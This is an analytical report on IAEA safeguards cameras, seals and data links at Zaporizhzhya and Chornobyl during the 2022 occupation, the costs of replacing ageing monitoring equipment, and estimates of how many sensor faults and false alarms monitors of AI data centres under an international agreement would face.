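A broken link causes no gap in the record until the local storage fills up. If a camera at Zaporizhzhya had room for 100 days of pictures, the amount in the IAEA's 2002 draft guidelines, the 13-day outage from 30 May would have used 13 per cent of it. When the link returned, the camera could send the backlog, and inspectors would receive the same pictures up to 13 days late. At Chornobyl, 58 days passed between the loss of the link and the inspectors' arrival, so equipment with the same capacity would have had room for another 42 days. If the site had stayed closed, the equipment would have begun to lose data around 7 June.

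The IAEA has not published the storage capacity of the monitoring systems at either site. On 9 March, Grossi said that both this capacity and the systems' working condition were uncertain. The agency knew that the equipment was designed to store data locally, but could not check from Vienna whether the equipment was doing so.

The Chornobyl site was without grid power from 9 to 14 March. Diesel generators supplied the most important safety systems, but the operator could not maintain normal lighting, ventilation or radiation monitoring. The IAEA has not reported whether the generators also supplied its own equipment. If its cameras had only a 48-hour battery, they would have stopped on 11 March and missed about three days. Even with power, they might have recorded little in the dark. However, the outage also made fuel harder to steal, because moving a fuel cask requires an electric crane.

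In May, the IAEA's *Update 74* (2022) reported that the agency had fully recovered the data from all unattended monitoring systems at Chornobyl. The agency's reports on Ukraine count cameras among these systems. The report is good evidence that the equipment had survived and that its memory had not filled up, but slightly weaker evidence that the record was unbroken, since "all the data" could mean everything the equipment had recorded.

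Inspectors verified the nuclear material at Chornobyl on 26–27 April, and the IAEA credits this check with re-establishing continuity of knowledge. They may have checked the material directly, rather than wait for a review of eight weeks of pictures, because they were already on site and could get an answer sooner.

The IAEA had to rely on the recordings at Zaporizhzhya because no inspector could get there. According to the IAEA Bulletin, the agency began downloading the stored images when the link returned on 12 June, so that inspectors could confirm that continuity of knowledge had been maintained.

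Stored data cannot make up for lost warning time. If somebody had taken fuel from Chornobyl on 1 March, the pictures might have proved it, but the IAEA would not have seen them for eight weeks. That delay is still within the IAEA's three-month goal for detecting a diversion of spent fuel. In an occupation twice as long, the IAEA would have missed the goal even if the equipment had stored every picture.

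### Repairs at two occupied sites

The two sites needed different repairs, mainly because the IAEA could reach only one. At Chornobyl, technicians repaired the monitoring systems and installed satellite links in late April, when mines and destroyed bridges still made the area difficult to reach. Ukraine's regulator reported on 20 May that these hazards were preventing it from inspecting the plant. One facility needed further work by the operator before it could transmit data again.

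The satellite link was a better backup than a second local connection, because one shell or power cut can disable both a phone line and a mobile network. But it could not help if the equipment sending it data had failed. This probably happened at the two Chornobyl facilities that stopped transmitting in June, less than two months after the upgrade. Grossi said technicians would have to return if the fault was in the safeguards equipment.

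At Zaporizhzhya, the plant's Ukrainian staff, working under Russian occupation, helped IAEA technicians restore the connection on 12 June and again on 1 July. The IAEA praised operators for helping it troubleshoot problems remotely. Without that help, either outage could have lasted until September. Shelling damaged the plant's telephone line in late August, but the IAEA did not report whether this interrupted any safeguards data. By September, the agency still had not been able to install a satellite link at the plant, and it said that keeping the existing lines open was imperative.

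### Work that needed an inspector

Grossi argued throughout 2022 that remote data could not replace inspectors. In June he warned that safeguards in Ukraine "will be compromised" if he could not send a team to Zaporizhzhya.

After a reactor is refuelled, an inspector has to check the contents of the core before the operator closes the vessel. The IAEA also has to verify each plant's whole inventory about once a year, and never more than 14 months after the previous check. By mid-July 2022, this check was overdue at two of Zaporizhzhya's six reactors, which the operator had refuelled and had to leave open. Inspectors did the work in September, at least six weeks late. During the same visit they checked the dry store's cask seals, which the IAEA cannot read remotely.

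The other three plants were far enough from the front line for regular inspections. By early September, inspectors had made eight trips to them and verified seven refuelled cores and two transfers of spent fuel casks. Remote monitoring therefore had to replace inspections mainly at the occupied sites, where its data links were also least reliable.

The IAEA responded by keeping staff in Ukraine. It has had staff at Zaporizhzhya since September 2022, and during 2023 it kept them continuously at all five sites, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine*. By 29 August 2025, these deployments totalled 474 person-months, or about 13 people at a time over three years. Most of the work concerns safety, but the teams usually include safeguards inspectors, and the agency schedules them to be there when an inventory check or fuel transfer is due. Separate missions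 install and maintain equipment.

In the summer of 2025, the IAEA team stationed at Zaporizhzhya still could not enter the western parts of the turbine halls, and fighting delayed staff rotations. The IAEA reports that these restrictions limit its safety assessment, but it does not link them to any missed safeguards check.

### Spent fuel transfers to Chornobyl

A central dry store on the Chornobyl site takes spent fuel from the Rivne, Khmelnytskyy and South Ukraine plants. An inspector has to verify the fuel before the operator closes the cask, so it is better to postpone the transfer if no inspector can attend. At least one operator postponed moving fuel from a pond to dry storage in the first weeks of the war, and the IAEA changed its inspection plan to match.

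As written, the IAEA's accounts of what happened next contradict each other. In July 2024, it reported that transfers from the three plants had "continued for the second year". In August 2025, it reported that the same transfers had been suspended since 2022 because of the war and had now resumed.

Inspectors verified two cask transfers in 2022, so some fuel was moving, but the agency did not give their destination. The 2025 report may have described an earlier suspension and restart as if they were recent. Fuel was clearly moving by the summer of 2025, when the IAEA verified shipments from Rivne and South Ukraine. The central store relies on unattended monitoring with remote data transmission, so it needs a dependable link for as long as it holds fuel.

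A separate operation moves old fuel from Chornobyl's own pond into dry storage on the same site. The IAEA reported in both years that its safeguards there had continued as conditions allowed.

### Drawing conclusions despite the gaps

The IAEA draws its conclusions about a state once a year, so inspectors may be able to fill a data gap from March before the year ends. By 9 November 2022, the agency had recovered the Chornobyl data, re-verified the material there and completed the overdue checks at Zaporizhzhya. It had carried out 20 safeguards missions since the invasion.

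The IAEA also had sources of information besides its own equipment. Analysts used satellite images to follow damage and activity at the plants, with daily images of Zaporizhzhya just before the September mission. Ukraine's regulator continued to report transfers of nuclear material within Zaporizhzhya, although it had formally told the IAEA in March that it had lost control of the material there. These reports were useful because inspectors could compare them with the camera record and, from September, with the fuel itself.

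Inspectors made nine visits under the Additional Protocol to look for undeclared activities. Three followed Russian allegations that Ukraine was developing "dirty bombs", which spread radioactive material with ordinary explosives. Inspectors found no sign of undeclared nuclear activities or material at those three sites, though laboratories had not yet analysed the environmental samples.

In July 2022, Ukraine reported losing control of nuclear material at three small locations in the south-east. Neither the September nor the November report mentions an inspection at any of them. The agency said that it would consider the late inventory checks at Zaporizhzhya when drawing its conclusions for the year, but did not say how much weight it would give them.

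The IAEA stated in four reports, from April, September and November 2022 and August 2025, that it had found no indication of a proliferation concern. Each finding covers only the information the agency had at the time. Euromaidan Press' *IAEA says Ukraine advances nuclear security amid Russia's war* (2024) reports that an IAEA official told a working group that Ukraine had received a positive safeguards assessment for 2023. The article does not give the assessment's wording, so it is weak evidence of how the agency treated any remaining gaps.

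The occupation also led to a dispute over construction at Zaporizhzhya's monitored dry store. In October 2022, Ukraine complained that Russian nationals were building an unknown structure there, in violation of the plant's licence. The IAEA replied that its inspector on site had received technical details of the work, whose stated purpose was to improve physical protection. It agreed that it should have received advance notice through an update to the facility's design information, but judged its safeguards measures still adequate. That judgement was reasonable while an inspector could see the construction. Six months earlier, with nobody on site, the agency would have had to rely on satellite images and whatever its cameras covered.

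At Zaporizhzhya in the summer of 2022, the IAEA had neither access nor a data link for 19 days. The loss of required records, which the Arms Control Association names as a further test of safeguards, did not occur there. The regulator kept sending reports and the plant's staff helped repair the link, so the IAEA never had to rely entirely on satellite images, which cannot show fuel inside a reactor building.

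## Replacing ageing cameras and seals

The IAEA will eventually have to replace the cameras that kept recording at Zaporizhzhya, even if none of them breaks. Safeguards cameras contain commercial chips, sensors and memory, and manufacturers often stop making these within a few years. A camera with discontinued parts still works, but nobody can repair it once the spares run out.

Losing the manufacturer's support can be just as serious, because fixing a firmware fault requires the design documents and source code. Pepper and colleagues point out that one contractor sometimes designs a safeguards system and another makes it. This works only if the designer documents the system in detail and is willing to share the documents.

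Cryptography can also become outdated while the equipment stays the same. The IAEA trusts a picture because of its authentication code, so a working camera is useless if somebody can forge that code. The US government adopted the DES cipher in 1977, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built a machine that found a DES key in 56 hours. New firmware can add a stronger method only if the camera's processor can run it.

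Repairs cost more per camera as a model becomes rare. Suppose the IAEA spends €200,000 a year on technicians, test equipment and parts for one model. This comes to €200 per camera when 1,000 are in service, but €2,000 when only 100 are left.

### From film to tape

The Super 8 film cameras were still working well when the IAEA had to replace them because, according to *Transition to CCTV surveillance for safeguards*, they were no longer available. The agency had spent years improving them. A 1977 IAEA article describes how engineers cut the system's weight from 18.2 kilograms to 2.6 kilograms in the latest test model and extended its battery life with an electronic timer.

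The film was the main limitation. One cartridge held 7,200 pictures, so for it to last 90 days, the camera could take only one picture every 18 minutes. The pictures carried no date, and radiation could affect the film. The IAEA had to process the film, so inspectors could not discuss the pictures with the operator during the visit.

Television avoided these problems, and the IAEA installed its first system in about 1976. A single tape held 180,000 dated pictures. After a year and a half, the agency described the systems as very reliable and said they had needed no maintenance. This was weak evidence, because it had installed only a few. By 1987, after ten years of experience, it had found that the recorders were the most critical component and that it had to work actively on reliability.

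Gartner and Dawes describe the plan to replace the film cameras at about 290 facilities between 1989 and 1994. Planners listed more than 200 tasks and 73 potential risks, many of which existing practice already covered. The agency considered designs from the United States, Japan and West Germany. It went ahead with the American one, the modular integrated video system (MIVS), for its features and reliability, and because production units were available.

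| | Twin film camera | MIVS |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | About $2,300 | About $13,000 |
| Film or tape for 90 days | $10, before processing | $20 |
| Weight | 6.5 kg | 28 kg |
| Power | Two AA batteries | Mains, with a 3-hour backup |
| Light needed | About 25 lux | About 0.05 lux |
| Repair on site | Replace the whole system | Swap a module |

Equipping all 290 facilities with one unit each would have cost about $3.8 million, compared with $0.7 million for film cameras. The new system worked in much dimmer light, but unlike a camera running on AA batteries, it could fail during a long power cut. The camera could be up to 60 metres from its recorder. The designers assumed that outsiders could reach the connecting cable, so they had to add circuits to authenticate the video signal.

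MIVS recorded on 8-mm video tape, which, like Super 8 film, was sold mainly for home use, so the IAEA had replaced one consumer product with another whose production it could not control. The first production MIVS unit went into service in February 1990. Within a few years the IAEA began developing digital replacements because spare parts and manufacturer support for its analogue systems were becoming hard to get.

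### From the DCM-14 to the current cameras

The DCM-14 digital camera module had no tape to jam, but neutrons could corrupt its electronic memory, which was its weakest component. In most versions, the video camera was also separate from the module, so the IAEA had to protect both units and the cable between them.

The DCM-14 module lasted much longer than MIVS. ISPO's *Liaisons* (2009), the newsletter of the office that manages American technical support for the IAEA, reported that the module was nearing the end of its life after more than a decade of reliable service, and that critical components had become obsolete. The IAEA had started planning the Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS) in 2003, and awarded the project to a German-American partnership in late 2004. By early 2009 part of the work was six months late. Key contractor staff had left, the software had unexpected problems,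 and the IAEA had been slow to specify how the cameras should encrypt their data.

The new camera has its image sensor on the same circuit board as its processor, inside one tamper-indicating housing, so there is no video cable to protect. The sensor has five megapixels, enough for one camera with a fisheye lens to record several views. This can reduce the number of cameras needed, but if that camera fails, all its views are lost.

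ISPO expected the first replacements in the second half of 2010 and some DCM-14s to stay in service for up to seven years after the new system's release. The transition took much longer. *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)* (2014), a conference abstract, reports that the project had reached field implementation that October. The IAEA had installed 881 of the new cameras by the end of 2018 and 1,031 by the end of 2019. In mid-2025 it described the transition as almost complete.

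It is unclear how many old cameras were left at the end of 2019. The IAEA had 1,425 cameras of its own and shared another 195 with the national or regional authorities that owned them. If the 1,031 new cameras were all the IAEA's own, it had 394 left to replace. If they included the shared ones, up to 589 remained. At the 2019 pace of 150 a year, the IAEA would have finished between the summer of 2022 and the end of 2023.

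The pandemic probably accounts for part of the delay. The IAEA's *Development and Implementation Support Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023* describes quarantines that kept technicians from travelling, a maintenance backlog that would strain staff throughout 2022, and supply problems with rechargeable batteries and solid-state storage. Technicians can also reach some cameras only when the reactor shuts down. If they can't replace a camera during one shutdown, they may have to wait 18 months for the next.

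The new cameras' storage cards need shielding from neutrons. The cameras also depend on batteries, and the IAEA reports a shortage of highly reliable ones that can last for long periods in extreme environments. More of the cameras' functions now depend on software. A German-funded support project supplies firmware updates for problems found in acceptance tests and in the field, and adapts the cameras when the IAEA changes its system for managing cryptographic keys.

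In 2022, before the current camera system was fully in place, the IAEA was already drafting requirements for a successor to enter service after 2028. ISPO's newsletter reported that the current system's developers had planned for 15 to 20 years of use, a period that ends between 2029 and 2034 if counted from 2014. The current system took about 22 years from the start of planning until the changeover was nearly complete. If its successor takes as long, the last of today's cameras will stay in service until about 2044.

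### New metal and electronic seals

The metal cap seal has outlasted three generations of cameras, largely because it contains no electronics. Enders, Baird and colleagues report in *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* that the IAEA has used it in various forms for over 50 years. They add that a seal so ingrained in safeguards culture is hard to replace, and that a new one has to balance cost, security and ease of use.

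The IAEA is replacing the seal because an inspector on site cannot tell it from a counterfeit, which the agency had already described as its main drawback in 1977. Every seal an inspector checks therefore has to go to Vienna. The agency verified 27,900 seals of all types in 2021, according to the IAEA Bulletin.

The agency's engineers designed the replacement, the Field Verifiable Passive Seal, which inspectors can check in place. If a seal is damaged or false, the inspector finds out while still at the facility and can start re-verifying the material immediately. The IAEA reported in 2025 that the new seal was gradually replacing the old one.

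The IAEA has also begun replacing its fibre-optic electronic seal, the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS), with the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal (AUAS). "Asymmetric" presumably refers to public-key cryptography, in which the seal signs its data with a private key and others check the signature with a public one. In a symmetric system, the same secret key creates and checks an authentication code, so anyone who can check a seal's data can also forge it. Public-key signatures are therefore particularly useful when the IAEA shares a seal with a national authority, because the authority can confirm that the data are genuine without being able to fake them.

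In 2019 the IAEA tested prototypes of two alternative designs for a new active optical loop seal and planned to merge their best features. The Active Universal Asymmetric Seal (AUAS) probably came from this work. A procurement notice, the IAEA's *Testing and assembly of Active Universal Asymmetric Seal (AUAS)* (2024), invited companies to quote for the work. By mid-2025 the new seal was in use at eight facilities in four states. At the end of 2019, 559 electronic seals were transmitting data to headquarters, so most of the replacement work probably still lies ahead.

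The IAEA also finished designing a wireless version in 2024. It should avoid outages from damaged data cables, but radio interference could interrupt transmission, and the radio will use battery power. The agency does not appear to have published failure rates for either version.

### Choices in planning a replacement

A manager can replace equipment at a set age or wait until it fails. The better choice depends on how the chance of failure changes with age, and on how much more a failure costs than a planned replacement:

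average cost per year = [planned cost × R + failure cost × (1 − R)] ÷ average time in service

R is the chance that a unit is still working at the planned replacement age. Suppose a planned replacement costs €5,000, and a failure costs €25,000 because it requires a special trip and extra checks on the material. The figures below compare two kinds of equipment that both last 13.4 years on average. One wears out, so its failure rate rises with age, and the other has a constant failure rate.

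| Policy | Cost per year if it wears out | Cost per year at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replace at 7.5 years | €1,010 | €2,360 |
| Replace at 15 years | €1,460 | €2,050 |
| Replace only on failure | €1,870 | €1,870 |

Replacing equipment at 7.5 years almost halves the cost if the equipment becomes more likely to fail with age, but raises the cost if the failure rate is constant. Many electronic components fail at a roughly constant rate for years, so replacing them at a set age makes sense mainly if spare parts or support will be unavailable by then, or the cryptography will be outdated.

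The IAEA can wait for equipment to fail only while it has spares, so when a model goes out of production, the manager has to decide how many to buy. At the failure rate from the 1990s field test, one per camera every 170 months, the IAEA should expect about 38 failures among 400 old cameras if it replaces them steadily at 150 a year. If replacing them takes five and a half years, it should expect about 78 failures and would need about 92 spares to be 95 per cent sure of having enough. A delay can therefore use up a stock that seemed generous. Working cameras removed from other sites can make up some of the shortfall. Batteries are harder to stockpile because they deteriorate on the shelf.

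Old and new cameras can also run side by side. The designers of the current system made its recording equipment compatible with DCM-14 cameras, so technicians could replace a server first and some of the old cameras later. This also gets more use out of recently bought equipment. But the IAEA has to support two generations of cameras at once, and a fault in the new recording equipment can affect both.

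Running old and new equipment side by side for a trial period can reveal faults in the new design without risking the record. Suppose a new camera has a hidden flaw that stops it once a year on average. A three-month trial has a 22 per cent chance of revealing the flaw at one site and a 92 per cent chance across ten sites. The sites need to include the harshest conditions the camera will face.

Uniform equipment needs fewer spares and less training, but Pepper and colleagues consider it impossible, and often undesirable, to configure every unit identically. Even the current cameras come in several versions. In 2019, for example, the IAEA installed 21 modules that connect miniature analogue cameras to the new system for use in hot cells. Uniform equipment also means that one design flaw can affect every unit, as happened with the DCM-14. Buying two makes of camera would reduce this risk, but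 pairing a camera with a seal usually gives more protection and costs less to support.

Relying on one supplier has similar advantages and risks. For MIVS, the IAEA invited bids from several American and European companies and chose Aquila Technologies, partly for its competitive price. Such competition ends once the contract is signed, because only the winner may then be able to make the parts. The IAEA has tried to limit this dependence in its newer equipment by asking for standard, non-proprietary components in the current cameras where possible and by designing the new passive seal itself. If it also holds the full design documents for the AUAS, it can change the company that assembles those seals without changing the seal.

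### Paying for the next round

In June 2025, the IAEA's asset register listed about 55,600 items at headquarters and in 59 states. They had cost over €259 million in total, or about €4,700 each on average. The IAEA does not give a separate total for cameras and seals. Including infrastructure, the safeguards department's assets were worth €313 million.

The agency expects that from the late 2020s, replacing its current assets will cost more than it has received in past contributions. It did not publish the size of the gap. Replacing the registered items would cost about €26 million a year at their original prices if they last ten years on average, or about €17 million a year if they last 15.

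Cameras probably add to the problem because the IAEA bought so many of them within about a decade. Replacing 1,400 cameras evenly over 15 years would mean buying only about 93 a year. But the IAEA tends to replace each generation in a wave, when parts or support run out, and the next wave could begin soon after 2028.

Other organisations already pay for some of the cameras. The number owned by the IAEA fell from 1,563 to 1,425 during 2019, partly because the European Commission, Japan and ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine safeguards agency, bought new cameras for joint use. The IAEA loads its own cryptographic keys into these cameras to keep the data independent. Sharing saves money, but it makes the timing of the next replacement depend partly on the owners' budgets.

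The agency's regular budget is unlikely to close the gap. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) keeps the 2026 total at the 2025 level of €442.1 million. Member states rejected a proposal to raise it by 3.8 per cent a year, in line with prices. If prices do rise that fast, the 2027 budget will buy about 7 per cent less than the 2025 budget did. For the nuclear verification programme, which receives €171.4 million a year, this is equivalent to losing about €13 million in 2027.

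The IAEA's capital budget is €6.0 million in 2026, and the agency lists another €28.2 million of capital needs that year without regular funding. The unfunded amount rises to €31.4 million in 2027. These sums do not measure the shortfall for cameras and seals, because they cover investments across the agency, and the verification programme can also buy equipment from its operating budget.

The agency therefore relies on donors. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (January 2026) reported that the regular budget pays for inspections, while improvements to equipment and other capabilities depend increasingly on voluntary contributions. Its 17 top priorities for outside support include better cameras for future surveillance systems. Its longer list includes making equipment more reliable by monitoring its performance, but not as a top priority.

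Voluntary contributions make replacements hard to plan, because equipment keeps ageing in years when donors have no money to give. The IAEA wants some governments to commit to sustained funding for particular areas, and is considering a fund that could also accept contributions from private companies. If funding still falls short, some equipment will have to stay in service beyond its planned life. It would then make sense to start by replacing cameras that are the only safeguards measure on hard-to-check material, and to keep older cameras longer where seals protect the same material.

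## How many sensor faults an AI data centre monitor should expect

Some researchers want to use equipment like the IAEA's to verify international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). Companies train the largest AI models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, called accelerators, in data centres that are hard to hide. A state that had agreed to limit training could let inspectors monitor these chips, much as it lets the IAEA monitor nuclear fuel. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out terms that would let a large data centre stay in place, in private hands, if monitoring showed that it did only permitted work.

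No agreement to monitor AI data centres is in force, and nobody appears to have built a complete monitoring system, so there is no fault record. Any estimate has to combine the IAEA's figures with data on the chips, cables and servers that the sensors would monitor.

### The equipment in the proposals

Cameras and seals are the simplest part. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that inspectors count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. They think this could start immediately if the state granted access. Seals could go on the rack doors. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes combining tamper-evident cameras with access control and security functions on the chips.

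*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a kind of bookkeeping that power meters would support. The operator declares what its chips computed, and inspectors have a sample of that work rerun on trusted computers. The meters give an independent estimate of how much computing the chips did in total. If the declared work falls well short of that estimate, some chips may have been doing undeclared work.

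Data centres already meter their power, but the readings are hard to interpret. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates power monitoring as ready for rough detection only, because power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari also notes that no published study gives a false-positive rate for detecting training this way.

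A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a design in which the tap sends inspectors only hashes, short digital fingerprints of the traffic. The operator keeps the traffic itself for later spot checks. Other sensors raise an alarm if they detect radio or sound signals that could carry data past the taps.

Ordinary network taps are commercial products, and the Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 devices to tap and record its traffic. Taps for AI agreements, which two rival states would both have to trust, still need engineering tests. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps on a data centre's outside links would add less than 0.01 per cent to the cost of the data centre, and taps on its internal links would add 0.2 to 1.5 per cent.

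Security functions on chips are the least mature. NVIDIA's H100 accelerator counts its operations, but the counters are for debugging and do not resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that developing a tamper-resistant meter would take 18 months to four years, and that getting it into enough chips would take another four years.

### Ten thousand sensors

A data centre with 100,000 accelerators would have 12,500 servers in about 1,390 racks, assuming eight accelerators per server and nine servers per rack. If each rack has a camera, two seals, two power meters and two network taps, the site needs about 9,700 sensors, or roughly 10,000. Its 1,390 or so cameras would be about as many as the IAEA has worldwide.

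In the IAEA's field test of digital cameras in the 1990s, one failure occurred in 170 unit-months. At that rate, 10,000 sensors would produce about 59 failures a month. If the IAEA counted each month as one use, 99.9 per cent availability would mean a failure rate of 0.1 per cent per sensor per month, and the same 10,000 sensors would produce 10 failures a month.

A monitor should expect false alarms in addition to these failures. There is no published IAEA false alarm rate, so the monthly totals below use two assumed rates, one false alarm per 100 sensors every 90 days and one per sensor every 500 days.

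| Sensors | Failures, 1 per 170 months | Failures, 0.1% a month | False alerts, lower rate | False alerts, higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 59 | 10 | 33 | 600 |
| 100,000 | 588 | 100 | 333 | 6,000 |

With 10,000 sensors, staff would handle between 43 and 659 events a month, depending mostly on the false-alarm rate. If the number is near the top of that range, reducing false alarms would save far more work than buying sensors that fail less often. Either way, almost all the alerts would have innocent causes, because real violations should be rare.

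Software that classifies the work on the chips would add more false alarms. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative conditions. If they mistook 5 per cent of ordinary jobs for training, a data centre running 10,000 such jobs a month would get 500 false alarms a month.

Repair time determines how many sensors are out of service at once:

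sensors out of service = failures per month × repair time in months

At 59 failures a month, about two sensors would be out of service at any time if a technician replaced each one within a day, and 29 if replacement took 15 days. If failures went unnoticed until a quarterly visit, an average of 45 days, 88 would be out of service.

Pairing the sensors reduces the number of gaps, though not the number of failures. Suppose the 10,000 sensors form 5,000 pairs and repairs take 15 days. If failures are independent, the site will have about two occasions a year when both sensors in a pair are down. If one failure in ten has a shared cause, it will have about 37. Repairing sensors within a day would prevent only about two of those 37, because a shared cause disables both sensors at the same time.

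### Faults in the monitored hardware

Spent fuel can sit in a pond for years without needing a repair, but AI hardware fails often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports on a recurring training job at Meta that used about 32,000 GPUs, the most common type of accelerator. It had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, and 78 per cent of them were hardware-related. At the same rate, the data centre with 12,500 servers would have about 860 interruptions a month, including 670 from hardware. That is 11 times the higher estimate for sensor failures.

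Many interruptions don't require anyone to touch the hardware. *Leto* (2026) cites 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 per cent of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting could resolve 73 per cent. Clusters that run finished models may need fewer repairs. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) reports 5,762 restarts in 18 weeks on one such cluster, with a median recovery time of 3.5 minutes. Faults that required a GPU reset or replacement were rare there.

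For seals and cameras, the number of physical repairs matters more than the number of restarts. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month at IBM, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If these percentages refer to servers, the example data centre would have 250 to 625 server failures a month.

Estimates for network links vary more widely. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites monthly failure rates from Alibaba of 0.057 per cent for links between servers and their first switch, and 0.051 per cent for those switches. With one link per accelerator, the example data centre would have 57 link failures a month. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first link failure within half an hour even if each link lasted five years on average. That would mean about 1,670 link failures a month, 29 times as many. However,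 the five-year lifetime is an assumption, while Alibaba's figure comes from real operation.

Links also drop briefly and recover on their own, which engineers call flapping. *Ordered Chaos* (2026) cites 5,000 to 60,000 link flaps a day in production AI clusters. If a monitor raised an alert for each one, inspectors would get at least 150,000 alerts a month. The software would have to ignore very short interruptions, which could let the operator hide a deliberate one.

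There seems to be no recent public failure rate for data-centre power supplies. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attributes most of the server failures it describes to power faults, but does not say how often they happened.

Even a good estimate of the failure rate for one generation of chips could be several times too low for the next. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that the H100 runs less than a third as long between memory errors as its predecessor, the A100.

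### How repairs break seals and change readings

To replace a server, a technician has to open the rack. If 250 to 625 servers fail each month and the failures are spread randomly, technicians will have to open between 42 and 74 per cent of the racks at least once in 90 days. A metal seal on each door would be of little use, because inspectors would find about half of them broken by routine repairs.

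With electronic seals, staff could check the logged openings against the repair records, but they would have hundreds to check every month. Sealing each server separately would leave 86 to 94 per cent of the seals intact after 90 days. But the site would need 12,500 seals instead of about 2,800, and the extra seals would have their own failures and false alarms.

Inspectors will not be able to settle every case from the repair records. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes 55 days of operation with 504 GPUs, during which operators took servers out of use because of confirmed faults, poor performance or simple caution. So if an inspector finds nothing wrong with a removed server, that is only weak evidence that the operator invented the repair. Cameras will also record chips leaving the building when a vendor takes hardware away, and inspectors need serial numbers to check that the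 same chips, or declared replacements, come back.

Some faults change readings without stopping any equipment. Accelerators can keep working at reduced speed, and *MCCL* cites evidence that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average, while those from faulty hardware can last much longer. If slow hardware cut a data centre's output by 2 per cent while its power use hardly changed, the declared work would leave the capacity of 2,000 accelerators unexplained, which could look like a hidden training run.

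Chips can also give wrong answers without reporting an error, which is called silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to it during 54 days of training a model on 16,000 GPUs, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training its Gemini models. At Meta's rate, 100,000 accelerators would have about 21 such interruptions a month. If inspectors reran an affected step on sound hardware, their result would not match the operator's, and an honest declaration would look false. Inspectors would rarely come across such a case because they would rerun only a small sample of steps.

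Cankaya lists other innocent reasons for a mismatch, including a bit flipped by a cosmic ray and a mistake in the checking software. He argues that the two sides need to identify the typical false positives through testing.

False alarms would do more damage with tamper-responsive enclosures. These can erase a chip's keys or disable the chip when they detect an intrusion, so a faulty sensor could disable a working server. If false alarms triggered one enclosure in 1,000 each month, the data centre would lose 12 or 13 servers a month. Many such designs also need a battery. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests avoiding the battery by deriving the key from physical measurements of the enclosure, so that opening it destroys the key even when the power is off.

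### How the environment differs from a nuclear plant

| Condition | Nuclear facility | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation | Strong neutron and gamma radiation in some rooms | Natural background |
| Heat | Warm halls, sealed camera housings | Hot air behind every rack |
| Vibration | Cranes and pumps nearby | Fans and cooling pumps running constantly |
| Servicing | Little work on stored fuel | Repairs every day |
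| Power and network | Often shared with the facility | Possibly shared with the monitored hardware |

Heat could be a problem for sensors in a data centre, although the neutrons that disabled the IAEA's DCM-14 cameras would not be. On the same assumptions as for IAEA electronics, a sensor at 45°C behind a rack would age about five and a half times as fast as one at 25°C in front of it. Moving the sensor to the front could therefore improve its reliability more than using a better component would.

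Network taps have a particular weakness because most would connect to optical cables. *SHIFT* (2025) reports that optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals into light and back, fail more often than copper cables. Cisco, which sells networking equipment, says high speeds make transceivers more vulnerable to dust, heat and mechanical stress. A passive tap also diverts part of the light from the original cable, and will cause the link to fail if the remaining signal is too weak. Cankaya treats the effect of this loss on the fastest internal links as an open question.

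Dust is worst when a data centre is new. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) describes sites with hundreds of thousands of fragile optical cables, a significant share of which malfunction, some because construction dust has got into the connectors. Inspectors would probably be installing their own equipment while the site is new, when network faults are most common and nobody yet knows what normal readings look like.

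Shared power and networks are a more lasting problem. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports eight system-wide outages in 855 days on Delta, a computer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 GPUs: three from network problems, two from the file system, two for maintenance and one from a tornado that disturbed the power supply. At that rate, the chance of at least one system-wide outage in a 90-day inspection interval is 57 per cent. Sensors that depended on the same network or power supply could all stop sending data at once.

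A power cut matters less at an AI data centre than at a fuel pond in one respect, because accelerators cannot train anything without power. Power meters and taps therefore miss nothing important if they lose power with the racks they monitor, as long as they come back on at the same time. Cameras and seals need their own batteries, because someone could carry chips out during the outage.

The operator has staff on site every day, so repairs could be much quicker than at a nuclear plant, but the inspectors may not want those staff to handle the sensors. A fault can also go unnoticed in a busy building. Cui and colleagues describe a memory error on Delta that persisted for 17 days because there was no monitoring to prompt a reset.

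### Which IAEA figures transfer

The rate of one failure per 170 unit-months is a rough starting point for cameras and little more than a guess for power meters and taps. It is based on a single failure, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for 10,000 sensors runs from one or two failures a month to about 330. The IAEA's figure of 99.9 per cent availability is even less suitable because its terms are undefined.

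The formulas for repair time, pairs and shared causes apply to any sensor. The main lesson of the DCM-14, that engineers should measure conditions at the site before writing the specification, also applies. One large difference is that inspectors can recount fuel after a gap in monitoring, but they cannot go back and measure what 100,000 chips were doing, because a finished computation leaves no inventory.

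### What a pilot would have to measure

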